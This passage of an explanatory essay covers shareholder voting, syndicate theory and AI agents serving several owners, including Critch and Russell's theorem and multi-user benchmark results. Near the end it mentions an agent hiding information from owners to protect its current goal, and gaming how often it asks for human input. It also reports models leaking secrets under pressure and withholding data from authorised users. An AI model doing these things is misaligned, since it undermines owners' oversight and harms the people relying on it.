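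This kind of takeover is now rare in the United States. Courts have made it hard to pay the remaining shareholders much less than the first offer, and company defenses known as poison pills effectively force bidders to win a vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift may continue because many boards and fund managers believe, mistakenly in their view, that the law requires them to maximize market value.

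A founder could try to prevent the drift by writing a mission into the firm's charter. *Benefit corporations*, for example, have a legal duty to pursue social and environmental benefits as well as profit. But Hart and Zingales doubt that courts can enforce such missions, since judges seldom overrule boards even when the only goal is profit. They see more promise in letting shareholders vote on broad policy. Unlike a takeover, a vote can move a firm in either direction, depending on what most shareholders want.

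### Selling shares or voting them

Investors who object to a firm's conduct can also sell their shares, and customers can boycott its products. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare these two kinds of *exit* with *voice*, which in their model means voting. Each firm does harm h unless it spends d to become clean. The change is good for society if h is greater than d. An investor who owns a fraction s of the firm votes for it if

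λ × (h − (1 − s) × d) > s × d

The left side is the investor's concern for other people multiplied by the difference between the harm avoided and the cost to the other owners. The right side is the investor's own part of the cost. Shareholders here count all of the harm, whereas in the 2017 model they counted only a part of it, in proportion to their shares. If s is tiny, the investor's own cost is close to zero, so anyone with even a little concern for others votes for the change whenever h is greater than d. If most investors are like this, a majority vote produces the best result for society.

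Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont. In 1984 DuPont could have spent $19 million to burn a toxic substance called PFOA, but it released the waste into the Ohio River, which cost society $350 million. The table compares two shareholders.

| Shareholder | Own cost of burning the waste | Net gain to everyone else | λ needed to vote for burning |
|---|---|---|---|
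| A family with 20% of DuPont | $3.8 million | $335 million | About 0.01 |
| An investor with $500,000 spread across the US stock market | $0.19 | $331 million | Less than one in a billion |

The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont at the time, but the calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision. In this model, large shareholders can make matters worse because they bear more of the cost of preventing harm, although economists usually welcome them because they monitor managers closely. Alice and Bob, who each own half a firm, are in a similar position to the Bronfmans.

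Selling has less effect because investors who don't mind the harm buy the shares. If a tenth of investors refuse to hold dirty firms, a dirty firm's value falls by only a tenth of the cost of becoming clean. Those who sell also give up the higher profits of dirty firms. If every firm faced DuPont's costs and no investor had a λ above 0.04, nobody would sell and no firm would become clean. A successful campaign might not last, because once some firms have become clean, the investors who sold have a reason to buy the more profitable dirty ones again. Selling can also lead firms to spend more on avoiding harm than the harm costs society.

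Boycotts work in much the same way in the model, by lowering the price of dirty goods instead of dirty shares. The evidence on boycotts is mixed. Broccardo and colleagues cite one study in which sales of French wine fell by 26% after France opposed the Iraq war, and another with a conflicting result. They also cite research on investors who sold shares in South African companies to protest apartheid, which found that this did not affect the share prices.

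Voting does better in the model only under certain assumptions:

- Most shareholders care at least slightly about other people. If most don't, a vote changes nothing, while selling or a boycott might still make some firms clean.
- Voters count the cost to other owners as well as the harm. If they ignore that cost, they may approve a cleanup that costs more than it is worth.
- Each voter owns a small part of many firms. If one vote covers all those firms, the cost to each voter is no longer negligible, and people who mind each further loss more than the last may approve too few cleanups.
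- Everyone knows the harm and the cost of preventing it.
- Somebody pays to put the question on the ballot, and the firm has to obey the result.

Exit can also change what people care about, because each well-known person or institution that joins a campaign makes news. The model leaves out this advantage.

Assuming that everyone knows the harm rules out the factual disagreements that made Alice and Bob's problem difficult. If Alice thought the river would dilute the waste and Bob thought the waste would kill the fish, a vote on the filter would mix their beliefs with their values. They could instead vote on how much the firm should spend to save each fish, and let experts or a betting market estimate how many fish the waste would kill.

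### Objections to voting on morals

Small shareholders have little reason to learn about a proposal, because one vote almost never decides the result. Broccardo and colleagues argue that people who care about others still have a reason to vote, since even a tiny chance of deciding the outcome matters if the benefit to others is large. But well-meaning voters who haven't studied the costs may still choose badly. They suggest that investment funds could advertise how they will vote, so that investors need only choose a fund.

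Majorities can also impose their morals on minorities. Friedman complained that activist shareholders try to make others contribute "against their will" to social causes. Broccardo and colleagues describe this as an advantage because, as with a tax, nobody can leave the cost to others once the majority has decided. If other owners outvoted Alice and installed the filter, she couldn't avoid the cost by selling, because her half would fetch 45 instead of 50. Hart and Zingales accept that market value might be the second-best goal if shareholders' social views differ enough.

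A third objection, made by Michael Jensen in 2001, is that managers with several goals, and no rule for trading one off against another, have no real goal and can justify almost any decision. Friedman had already said that social responsibility was often a "cloak" for actions with other motives. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* points out that a shareholder vote reduces this danger, because managers no longer choose the social goal on their own.

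An AI agent told to "make money and avoid harm" could defend any of the three plans in Alice and Bob's example. The owners could remove that freedom by telling it to subtract a single number, w, from the market value of any plan that pollutes the river. Expand then scores 100 − w, Expand with a filter scores 90, and Steady scores 80, so the agent installs the filter if w is more than 10. An owner who would set w at 15 and another who would set it at 50 can therefore give the same instruction for this decision.

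### Berkshire Hathaway's donations

Some moral decisions don't need a majority, because the firm can divide the money and let each owner direct a part. From 1981 to 2002, Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate then run by Warren Buffett, donated a fixed amount per share and let each shareholder choose the charities for their part. The amount was $2 in the first year. Buffett objected to the usual practice in large companies, where managers choose the charities and shareholders pay. Berkshire gave away $197 million under the program.

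Berkshire let its shareholders choose which charities received its donations, but it ended the program in 2003 because of a dispute over abortion. Shareholders had named organizations on both sides, and opponents of abortion boycotted Berkshire's businesses. Berkshire refused to restrict its owners' choices, and it kept the program until the boycotts began to reduce the income of independent sellers for The Pampered Chef, a kitchenware company it had recently bought. Those sellers had no say in the donations.

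Donations are the easiest case for Friedman's separation, yet people outside the firm still held it responsible for what individual owners chose. The method also wouldn't work for Alice and Bob's river, because their firm can't install a filter for Bob without installing it for Alice too.

### A pension fund that asked its members

Surveys may overstate people's moral concerns because their answers have no consequences for them. In *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, Bauer, Ruof and Smeets studied a vote with real consequences at Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, a €20.8 billion Dutch pension fund for shop workers. Members have to save through the fund, and poor returns can reduce their pensions.

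The fund was already using three of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals in its talks with companies. In June 2018 it asked 24,776 members whether to add a fourth, "responsible consumption and production", which would mean more talks about companies' conduct. The board promised to follow the majority. The researchers asked some members, chosen at random, whether to add the fourth goal and the others whether to leave it out, to test whether people simply accepted the option in front of them.

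Of the 1,669 members who voted, 67.9% wanted the fourth goal, 10.8% didn't, and the rest had no opinion. The wording made no difference to the result. Among those who expected the fourth goal to lower returns, 58% still supported it. The fund then increased the number of companies it held talks with from 394 to 568. It also shifted about €7.5 billion of shares toward companies that scored well on the four goals, a change that 74.4% of respondents had supported in a separate, non-binding question.

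The 58% figure is the best evidence that these members would give up money for their values, but it comes from a small group. Only about 15% of those who answered the question on returns expected them to fall, and more than 40% didn't know what to expect. Turnout was 6.7%, and green party voters were somewhat overrepresented. When the fund surveyed members again in 2020, 77.1% supported the shift in its shares and 56.5% supported the extra talks.

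The fund later tried to inform its members before asking for their views. *Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an assembly of 49 members, drawn by lot from volunteers, who spent three days in 2024 hearing experts and talking to one another. The share who wanted more sustainable investing rose from 23.8% to 62.8%, mostly because members who had no opinion at first formed one.

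The researchers' surveys suggest that the members changed their minds more about facts than about values. The share willing to give up some returns fell only slightly, from 55.8% to 53.5%, while the share who thought sustainable investing did more good than ordinary investing rose from 56.1% to 90.7%. Discussion can evidently change what owners want from a manager even if their values stay the same.

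The assembly recommended more *impact investing*, which aims to do measurable social or environmental good as well as earn a return. Because this could lower pensions, the board held a binding vote of all members in 2025. It emailed about 220,000 people, and 13,619 took part. Among those with an opinion, 47.9% voted to expand impact investing and 15.6% to stop it. The board agreed to invest an additional €300 million to €1.2 billion.

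Some randomly chosen voters heard what the assembly had recommended. Hearing this raised support for expansion by 8.6 percentage points among those who also learned about the three days of discussion, and by 7.6 points among those who heard only that other members had recommended it. The difference is too small to show that learning about the discussion persuaded anyone. An AI agent that tells owners what their peers think before a vote could therefore influence the result without giving them any new information about the plan.

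### Passing votes through to investors

Many people own shares only through index funds, which hold a slice of every company in a market. The fund manager usually casts the votes for those shares. The three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together hold roughly 20% of the US stock market, according to *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2026). All three now offer *pass-through voting*, which lets investors decide how to use the votes attached to their part of a fund. Most choose from a menu of general policies instead of voting on each proposal.

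BlackRock began its program in 2022 with institutional clients, such as pension funds, and later opened it to some individuals. By June 30, 2026, clients with $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion in eligible assets, or about 23%, were using it.

Individual investors have shown less interest. Vanguard's program offered them five policies:

- follow Vanguard's own voting policy
- follow the recommendations of each company's board
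- follow an environmental and social policy from Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting
- follow a policy from another adviser, Egan-Jones, that focuses on investors' wealth
- copy the votes of other shareholders

Brav and colleagues studied eight Vanguard funds, worth $268 billion, in a program that let investors choose a voting policy. Between July 2024 and June 2025, investors with 2.8% of that money chose one. By value, 35% of their choices were for Vanguard's own policy, 24% for the boards' recommendations, 23% for Egan-Jones and 18% for Glass Lewis. Hardly anyone chose to copy other shareholders. So the program moved less than 2% of the money away from Vanguard's policy, and that was split among several others. Yet in a 2025 survey, 66% of investors said they would be interested in such a program through their retirement plan.

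ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Adds $1.4T S&P Funds to Investor Proxy Program* (2025) reports that more than 80,000 investors chose a policy in the 2025 voting season. By March 2026, the program had grown to 32 funds and about 22 million investors with nearly $4 trillion, and Vanguard had added a website for people who hold its funds through other firms (Vanguard, 2026). Convenience may affect participation, since Vanguard found in an earlier trial that people who held its funds directly were about twice as likely to take part.

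The Glass Lewis policy differed from Vanguard's in 25–29% of votes, while the company boards' recommendations did so in about 1%. Brav and colleagues estimated that 14 of 132 close votes in 2025 would have had a different result if everyone in Vanguard's US stock index funds had chosen policies in the same proportions as those who did choose. Some shareholder proposals that Vanguard and the managers opposed would have passed, and some executive pay plans that they supported would have lost. The estimate assumes that the other 97% would choose as the first 2.8% did, which is doubtful because people who sign up early may hold unusual views.

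Choosing a policy also doesn't give an investor full control. Brav and colleagues examined 1,014 votes on company directors in which Glass Lewis's environmental and social policy differed from its standard policy. They found a reason for the difference in the written guidelines for only 664 of the votes. Glass Lewis apparently used its own judgment in the rest, much as an AI agent has to when its owners' instructions don't cover a case.

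A fund also needs a rule for the votes of investors who never choose. While participation is this low, that rule affects far more votes than the menu does. At present the fund manager casts those votes. The manager could instead split them in proportion to the choices of investors who took part, but that would give a small and unrepresentative group control of everyone's votes. Copying other shareholders' votes would let people outside the fund decide.

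## AI agents with several principals in theory, from 2017

A weighted average or a vote usually fixes each owner's influence before the AI agent learns anything new. In 2017 Critch and Russell proved that an agent whose owners have different beliefs may have to change that influence over time. If it doesn't, there can be another policy that every owner expects to be better.

Their argument starts with a bet on trivia. Two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 may bet $100 on the answer, though neither would base any decision on it. The birth year then matters to whoever holds the money, because it determines who gets paid. An agent with several owners is in a similar position whenever the owners disagree about what it will see.

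### One policy and several models of the world

A *policy* specifies what the agent does after every possible sequence of observations and actions. The owners choose one policy together before the agent starts. Each owner has a model of how the world might be, how the agent's actions would change it and what the agent would observe. Each also assigns a utility to every way events could unfold. Owners can differ on all of this, but their models must have the same possible actions, observations and number of steps, so that one policy can be applied in all of them.

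All the owners know the policy and one another's beliefs, and no longer want to revise their own beliefs. The agent can also choose between policies at random at the start.

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

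| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give it all to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

Both owners prefer the bet. But suppose the robot looks at the cake, updates each owner's expected utility, and adds the two with fixed weights of r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob. Whatever color it sees, giving Alice the whole cake then scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20.

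| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake |

With any fixed weights, at least one owner expects less than 27. The robot could settle the bet by using the color to break a tie only if it were equally willing to give the whole cake to either owner. That happens only when r is 1/2, but splitting the cake then scores 20 and giving it all to one owner scores 15, so the robot would split it.

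### The theorem

Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the agent always chooses the action with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁(o | a) × E₁(u₁) + w₂ × P₂(o | a) × E₂(u₂)

Here o is everything the agent has observed and a is everything it has done so far. P₁(o | a) is the probability that owner 1's original model assigned to those observations, given those actions. E₁(u₁) is the utility that owner 1 would now expect from the action, using owner 1's updated beliefs. The second half is the same for owner 2, and the formula extends to any number of owners.

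The agent uses each owner's beliefs to judge what an action would do for that owner. It also multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner assigned to the agent's observations, so owners who predict those observations well gain influence over what it does next.

Suppose the cake robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so Alice has 90% of the total. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake, as the bet requires.

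In the proof, an imaginary, hidden coin toss selects Alice or Bob before the agent starts. The world works as the selected owner thinks, and that owner's utility is the right one to pursue. The weights are the probabilities of the two results. An agent that maximizes expected utility in this imaginary world treats each observation as evidence about the toss, and the weights shift as it updates the probabilities. If the owners have the same beliefs, the observations reveal nothing about the toss, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

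The coin is only a mathematical device, since a good forecast of a cake's color doesn't make someone's wishes more important. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that it mixes "is" with "ought". He speculates that people who reason roughly this way may feel they are discovering moral answers by observing the world.

### Alice and Bob bet inside the firm

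In the earlier example of the firm that can choose Expand or Steady, suppose Alice and Bob have no outside market and no other money, but their agent can divide the firm's payout in any way. If it runs Steady and splits the 80 equally, each gets 40. If it pays all 80 to Alice when demand is high and to Bob when demand is low, each expects 0.7 × 80 = 56. They expected the same amount from Steady when they could trade in a complete market, so the agent has replaced the market by settling their bet inside the firm.

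Whether it does so depends on the starting weights:

| Alice's starting weight | Plan | Who gets the payout | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Steady | Bob | 0 | 80 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.4 | Steady | Alice if demand is high, Bob if it is low | 56 | 56 |
| Above 0.4 | Expand | Alice | 140 | 0 |

If Alice starts with a weight of 0.35 and demand is high, her weight becomes 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 and Bob's becomes 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195, so she gets the money. If demand is low, their weights become 0.105 and 0.455, so Bob gets it.

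Equal weights would leave Bob with nothing, though they may look fair for two equal owners. The policy would still be Pareto optimal, so Critch says that a bargain also has to give each side at least what it could get without an agreement. If Bob could insist on an equal split of Steady, he would reject any policy that gave him less than 40. Alice's starting weight would then have to be from 0.3 to 0.4.

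The owners could do better still if Alice had 70 of her own. She could buy Bob's half today for 70 and choose Expand. She would then expect 140 − 70 = 70, and Bob would have 70 for certain.

### Syndicates

Economists had studied groups like this long before. Robert Wilson's *The theory of syndicates* (1968) defined a *syndicate* as a group that makes a common decision under uncertainty and shares the payoff. Wilson, who later wrote the 1974 paper on spanning with Ekern, asked when such a group can behave like one person with a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. He thought the answer might help firms delegate decisions to professional managers. Unlike owners choosing a city for their office, a syndicate can divide money differently in each state of the world.

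Suppose Alice and Bob both have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of their money adds the same amount of utility. With equal starting weights, the efficient agent divides the payout in proportion to the probability each gave to the outcome that occurred. Under Steady, Alice gets 56 and Bob gets 24 if demand is high, and the reverse if it is low. The agent can then compare any two plans as if it were one person with logarithmic utility who gave high demand a probability of 0.5, the simple average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs. Using this average was only a compromise before, but here it is exactly right for every plan.

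This doesn't work for every pair of owners. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, show that if one member has logarithmic utility and the other has square-root utility, the group's apparent belief can depend on how much money it has. Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, finds that simple averaging is efficient only if everyone has logarithmic utility. In general, owners who bear more of the risk should have more influence on the group's beliefs, and an owner who is fully insured should have none. Suppose one owner bears 60% of the risk and thinks a flood is 1% more likely than an earthquake, while the others think the two are equally likely. The group should then treat the flood as about 0.6% more likely.

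Wilson had concluded that members with different beliefs can act as one person only if each member's payment in each state is a linear function of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius corrected this in the published version of *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983), stating that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary. Their draft gives a counterexample with three members. Two have logarithmic utility and together act like one person who holds their average belief. The third has square-root utility and holds that same average belief, so all three can act as one even though they don't share linearly. But the third member couldn't form a syndicate with only one of the others. An agent recruiting a new investor might therefore have to describe each existing owner's beliefs and tastes, because no single joint belief would summarize them.

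Wilson had already solved a special case, with payments over several periods, in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967). Critch and Russell's theorem is more general, since it allows any utilities and covers indivisible outcomes, such as the location of an office.

### A robot on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule in a simple computer simulation. An agent moves across a grid that represents a frozen lake. One owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice makes 20% of moves go wrong.

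When every move worked, the agent headed for goal 2 for eight moves, then turned toward goal 1. Each successful move cut the second owner's weight relative to the first owner's by 20%, so after eight moves it was about 17% of its starting level. In another run, the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. The owner who had thought this impossible immediately lost all influence, and the agent went to goal 2.

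Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing owner would still expect at each step. The owner of goal 2 remained hopeful until the agent turned away, when the expected reward fell sharply. They warn that such an owner may be tempted to end the cooperation. The simulation confirms that the agent settles bets as the theorem predicts, but it involved no people, so it can't show whether real owners would accept the result.

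### How owners lose influence

An owner can lose nearly all influence by being only slightly worse at forecasting. Suppose Alice gives high demand a probability of 0.7 every quarter, Bob gives it 0.3, and neither learns from experience. If demand is high in 52 of the next 100 quarters, both were far off, yet Alice's weight grows by a factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, relative to Bob's. If they started with equal weights, she ends up with 97% of the total. With 60 good quarters, the factor would be about 23 million. Bob would lose much less if his model allowed that he might be wrong, because his forecasts would improve as the results came in.

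The shift also affects decisions that have nothing to do with the forecasts. If Bob cares about a river and Alice doesn't, his poor forecasts of demand would lead the agent to give the river less weight. The owners could settle their bets only in money and keep fixed weights for everything else. They would give up some bets that both would have liked, but the weight on Bob's moral concerns wouldn't depend on how well he predicts demand.

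Bob may also refuse to accept his losses. He still owns half the firm, so he could try to change the agent's instructions. Critch and Russell say that better contracts depend on the owners' willingness to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case where owners keep some control over the agent.

### False beliefs and empty gains

In the conference's published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, one referee suggested that the rule discourages cheating, because owners gain influence by giving the agent a model that predicts well. But Critch had already listed false reports among the problems still to solve, and the cake example shows that his concern was justified.

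Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob pretends to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, Bob's weight is 0.25 instead of 0.05. Splitting the cake then scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.25 × 20 = 14, which is more than the 13.5 for giving it all to Alice. If the cake is green, Bob still gets all of it. By his true beliefs, he expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, up from 27. Alice expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than the 20 she would get if the robot always split the cake.

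Another referee doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough, or would want to. The referee also thought people often prefer a fair plan to a Pareto optimal one that favors someone else.

Even with honest reports, the gains may exist only in the owners' expectations. If the robot settles the bet, the owners' utilities total 30 whatever the color, compared with 40 if it splits the cake. In the firm, the total payout under Steady is 80 with or without the bet. Both bets fail the no-betting criterion because no shared belief would make both owners prefer them. Owners who accept that criterion must give up Pareto optimality as Critch and Russell define it.

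Their theorem also assumes that each owner's model is complete. If Alice knows that Bob has seen sales figures she hasn't, she should learn from his forecast instead of betting against it. Critch suggests that she might trade some of her weight for his information, but he doesn't work out how.

### Goals as incomplete contracts

Critch and Russell's policy covers everything the agent could ever observe. Economists call an agreement like this a *complete contingent contract*, because it specifies what happens in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who compared the box-carrying robot with a hired worker, point out that people can almost never write one. They argue that errors in an AI agent's goal are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for similar reasons:

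| Why contracts have gaps | Why AI goals have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Designers overlook side effects, such as a broken vase |
| Drafting more terms takes time and money | Designing a fuller goal takes time and money |
| A court couldn't check whether someone had kept a term | Nobody knows how to train an agent to pursue some goals |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | Designers expect to revise the goal |
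| The parties expect a court to fill the gaps | Designers expect someone else to fill the gaps |

Gaps cause more trouble when some goals are easier to measure than others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a 1991 argument by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom for paying teachers a fixed salary. If pay depended on test scores, teachers would spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. For the same reason, it can be better to reward an AI agent less strongly for results that are easy to measure.

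When owners have different values, one owner's goal may be easier to measure than another's. Alice's profit appears in the accounts, but damage to Bob's river may go unrecorded. An agent with a strong reward for profit and a vague instruction about the river would favor Alice, even if the owners had agreed that their interests should count equally. The owners could correct this by weakening the reward for profit or by paying for better measurements of the river.

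Another remedy economists have for incomplete contracts is to sell the firm to the agent. A manager who pays the owners a fixed sum and keeps all the profit has a strong incentive to run the firm well. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a goal based on the organization's overall results instead of one narrow task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of software that labels photographs on a social network. Its designers could also reward it for the network's size and advertising revenue, and penalize it for bad publicity. This would discourage offensive labels that nobody had thought to forbid. But if the owners disagree about which overall results are good, they have to settle that before they can write the broader goal.

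Planning to fill the gaps later carries another risk, because an agent that expects its owners to rewrite its goal may hide information from them to protect the current one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that owners might learn something from how willingly an agent asks for human input, since a badly aligned agent loses more when it is overruled. They add that if owners simply counted its questions, an agent could mislead them by asking only about decisions where it expects to lose little.

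Their main proposal is to build agents that can work out what a community would consider wrong, as the worker did with the vase. They treat this as a different task from learning what individuals want, because norms are patterns in a whole group's behavior. This helps when owners disagree, because an agent can conclude that it shouldn't cheat a supplier without knowing whether Alice or Bob has more influence. Norms won't help it choose between Expand and Steady, though, since both are acceptable ways to run a business.

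### Direct and social alignment

Even an agent that serves all its owners may harm other people. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system *directly aligned* if it pursues the goals of whoever operates it, and *socially aligned* if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. They give an example of a system that is directly but not socially aligned. A developer builds it to keep people on a social network for longer. It succeeds but also makes politics more polarized, and the developer leaves it running.

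A firm with several owners has both problems, because its owners form a small society. Korinek and Balwit say that social alignment can apply to groups of different sizes, such as a corporation's workers, shareholders and suppliers. An AI system that serves their collective interest is socially aligned within the corporation, even if it takes customers from a rival. It can also be aligned with the wider society, which accepts competition as long as firms follow the rules.

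Members of a group often disagree, so Korinek and Balwit don't require a complete ranking of the options. They call a system socially aligned if it never goes against a ranking that the group generally accepts. In the polluted river example, both owners rank Expand with a filter above Steady, so an agent that chose Steady would not be socially aligned. The owners disagree about the filter, so a socially aligned agent could choose Expand with or without it.

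If the group also includes a thousand people who live by the river and all want the filter, Alice's objection still prevents a unanimous ranking. But Korinek and Balwit also allow a lower standard, such as near-universal agreement, under which the agent has to install the filter. What the agent should do therefore depends on who is in the group and how much agreement is required, and the owners have an interest in keeping the group small.

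Society usually controls AI systems through the people who operate them. Korinek and Balwit argue that this is enough only if the operators follow society's norms and the systems do what the operators intend. Otherwise, society should also impose norms on the systems themselves. A rule that applied directly to the agent would protect the river even if Alice and Bob both told the agent to pollute it. Such rules can also be easier to enforce, since checking one algorithm for bias is easier than checking many loan officers.

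### Learning one goal from people who disagree

In practice, developers often train AI systems on people's choices instead of writing out a goal. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of outputs, and the developers fit a scoring model that predicts which one a person will choose. A common version assumes that

probability of choosing Expand = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is Expand's score minus Steady's. Suppose Alice and Bob each make 100 comparisons, and Alice always chooses Expand while Bob always chooses Steady. Expand wins half the time, so d is 0 and the agent is indifferent. If Alice makes 300 comparisons and Bob makes 100, Expand wins 75% of the time and d rises to about 1.1. Alice now gets her way because she answered more questions.

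The score also doesn't show why the owners disagree. The same d of 0 would result from two owners who didn't care and chose at random, two with opposite values, or two who disagreed only about demand and might have changed their minds after seeing a forecast.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates three sources of misalignment. The agent's goal may be a poor substitute for what people want, people may lack information about what the agent is doing, or the agent may serve some people at the expense of others. Fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the rest. For example, more comparisons from Alice would help the scoring model predict her preferences, but wouldn't help it serve Bob.

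LaCroix concludes that better engineering alone can't solve the problem. Institutions have to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and the people it affects need ways to challenge those decisions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) instead draws on contractualism, which judges a decision by whether the people it affects could agree to it, and adapts the idea to agents with limited time and computing power.

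Developers could also fit a separate scoring model for each owner. The number of comparisons an owner made would then affect how accurately the model predicted that owner's wishes, but not how much those wishes counted. The owners would still have to choose the weights, and the agent would have to ask for their forecasts separately.

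## AI agents as managers, in tests, businesses and law, 2025 to 2026

Even if Alice and Bob have agreed how much each owner's wishes count, their agent has to remember who asked for what and follow that agreement when their instructions conflict. Language models are given little training for this. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers mostly train models on conversations with a single user. When several people write to the same model, the software usually puts all their messages into one user's turn, with a name beside each.

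### Following orders from several people

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on a set of tasks called Muses-Bench. They describe the agent's job with a formula. From among the actions that the rules allow, the agent should choose the action a with the highest value of

w₁ × U₁(a) + w₂ × U₂(a) + …

Here U₁(a) measures how well action a serves user 1, and w₁ is the weight somebody assigns to that user in advance. The rules are hard constraints, so no benefit to a user can justify breaking them. Some rules rank one user's instructions above another's, and others limit who may see which information.

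If Alice and Bob have equal weights, Expand beats Steady. But if a rule gives Bob's instructions precedence and he orders Steady, the agent must obey. The weights stay fixed, whereas in Critch and Russell's theory they shift toward the owner who forecasts better.

Yang and colleagues test whether models comply with explicit priorities, and they leave how to combine preferences to future work. A high score suggests that an agent could carry out its owners' agreement, but not that it could find a fair agreement for them.

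In the first of three scenarios, users send the model instructions that may conflict. For example, the chief executive might order a halt to work on new models while an engineer asks to continue it and write about it on a personal blog. Each user has an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. The model has to pick the instructions it should follow and then carry them out.

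In the second scenario, the model controls access to confidential information, such as a salary database that a human resources director may see but an engineer may not. Some users lie about their permissions or pressure the model. In the third, the model schedules a meeting at a time that suits everyone who has to attend, though people may not say when they are free until asked.

The table shows the four models with the highest average scores, out of 100.

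| Model | Picking the right instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping people with permission | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

These models are good at obeying a clear ranking, but they do somewhat worse when instructions conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 for carrying out compatible instructions and 86.8 for conflicting ones. It kept almost every secret, but it often failed to give information to people who had permission to see it. Even the best model at arranging meetings failed a fifth of the time.

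Secrets became harder to keep as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and a manager would talk to its owners for far more than ten rounds. A leak could hurt owners who bargain through their agent. Bob needs at least 10 to accept Expand, and Alice would pay up to 30. If the agent reveals Bob's minimum, Alice can offer him 10 and keep nearly all of the gain.

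### One speaker instead of several

Yang and colleagues ran further tests on four models to find out why models have trouble with several users. In one, they kept the same participants and calendars, but a single organizer answered all the model's questions. The models' success at arranging meetings rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when people stated their availability at the start. The scheduling problem hadn't changed, so most of the difficulty must have come from keeping track of separate people.

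Choosing one person to speak to the agent for all the owners has drawbacks. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5.2 leaked protected information in 32% of conversations when it was alone with a user trying to extract secrets, and in none when legitimate users also took part. If a spokesperson is dishonest, the other owners may be the agent's best source of contrary evidence.

The models also differed in how they recognized authority. In one version of the test, people with junior job titles had the highest authority, and the models were told that titles didn't matter. This made no clear difference to three of the models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower at carrying out instructions. An agent influenced by titles in the same way might defer to a director who owns 5% of a firm over a retired clerk who owns 60%.

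Writing the rules down more carefully didn't reliably help. When the researchers gave the models a verified list of users and their authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8, and the other two showed no clear change. Owners would have to test their own agent with their own rules.

The exact scores deserve some caution because another language model played the users in two of the scenarios, and success at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them instead. The 26 models don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which Andon Labs put in charge of simulated vending machines.

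### The priorities behind an AI manager's choices

The models in Muses-Bench are told whose wishes come first. In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski studied whom an AI manager favors without such guidance, and how far its makers can change that. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, 1,000 decisions about wages, prices or spending on public benefits at imaginary firms. For each decision, they gave the model two to five options and told it how each option would affect shareholders, employees, customers and society.

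To turn its choices into priorities, they assumed that it scores each option by

U = (θ₁W₁^ρ + θ₂W₂^ρ + θ₃W₃^ρ + θ₄W₄^ρ)^(1/ρ)

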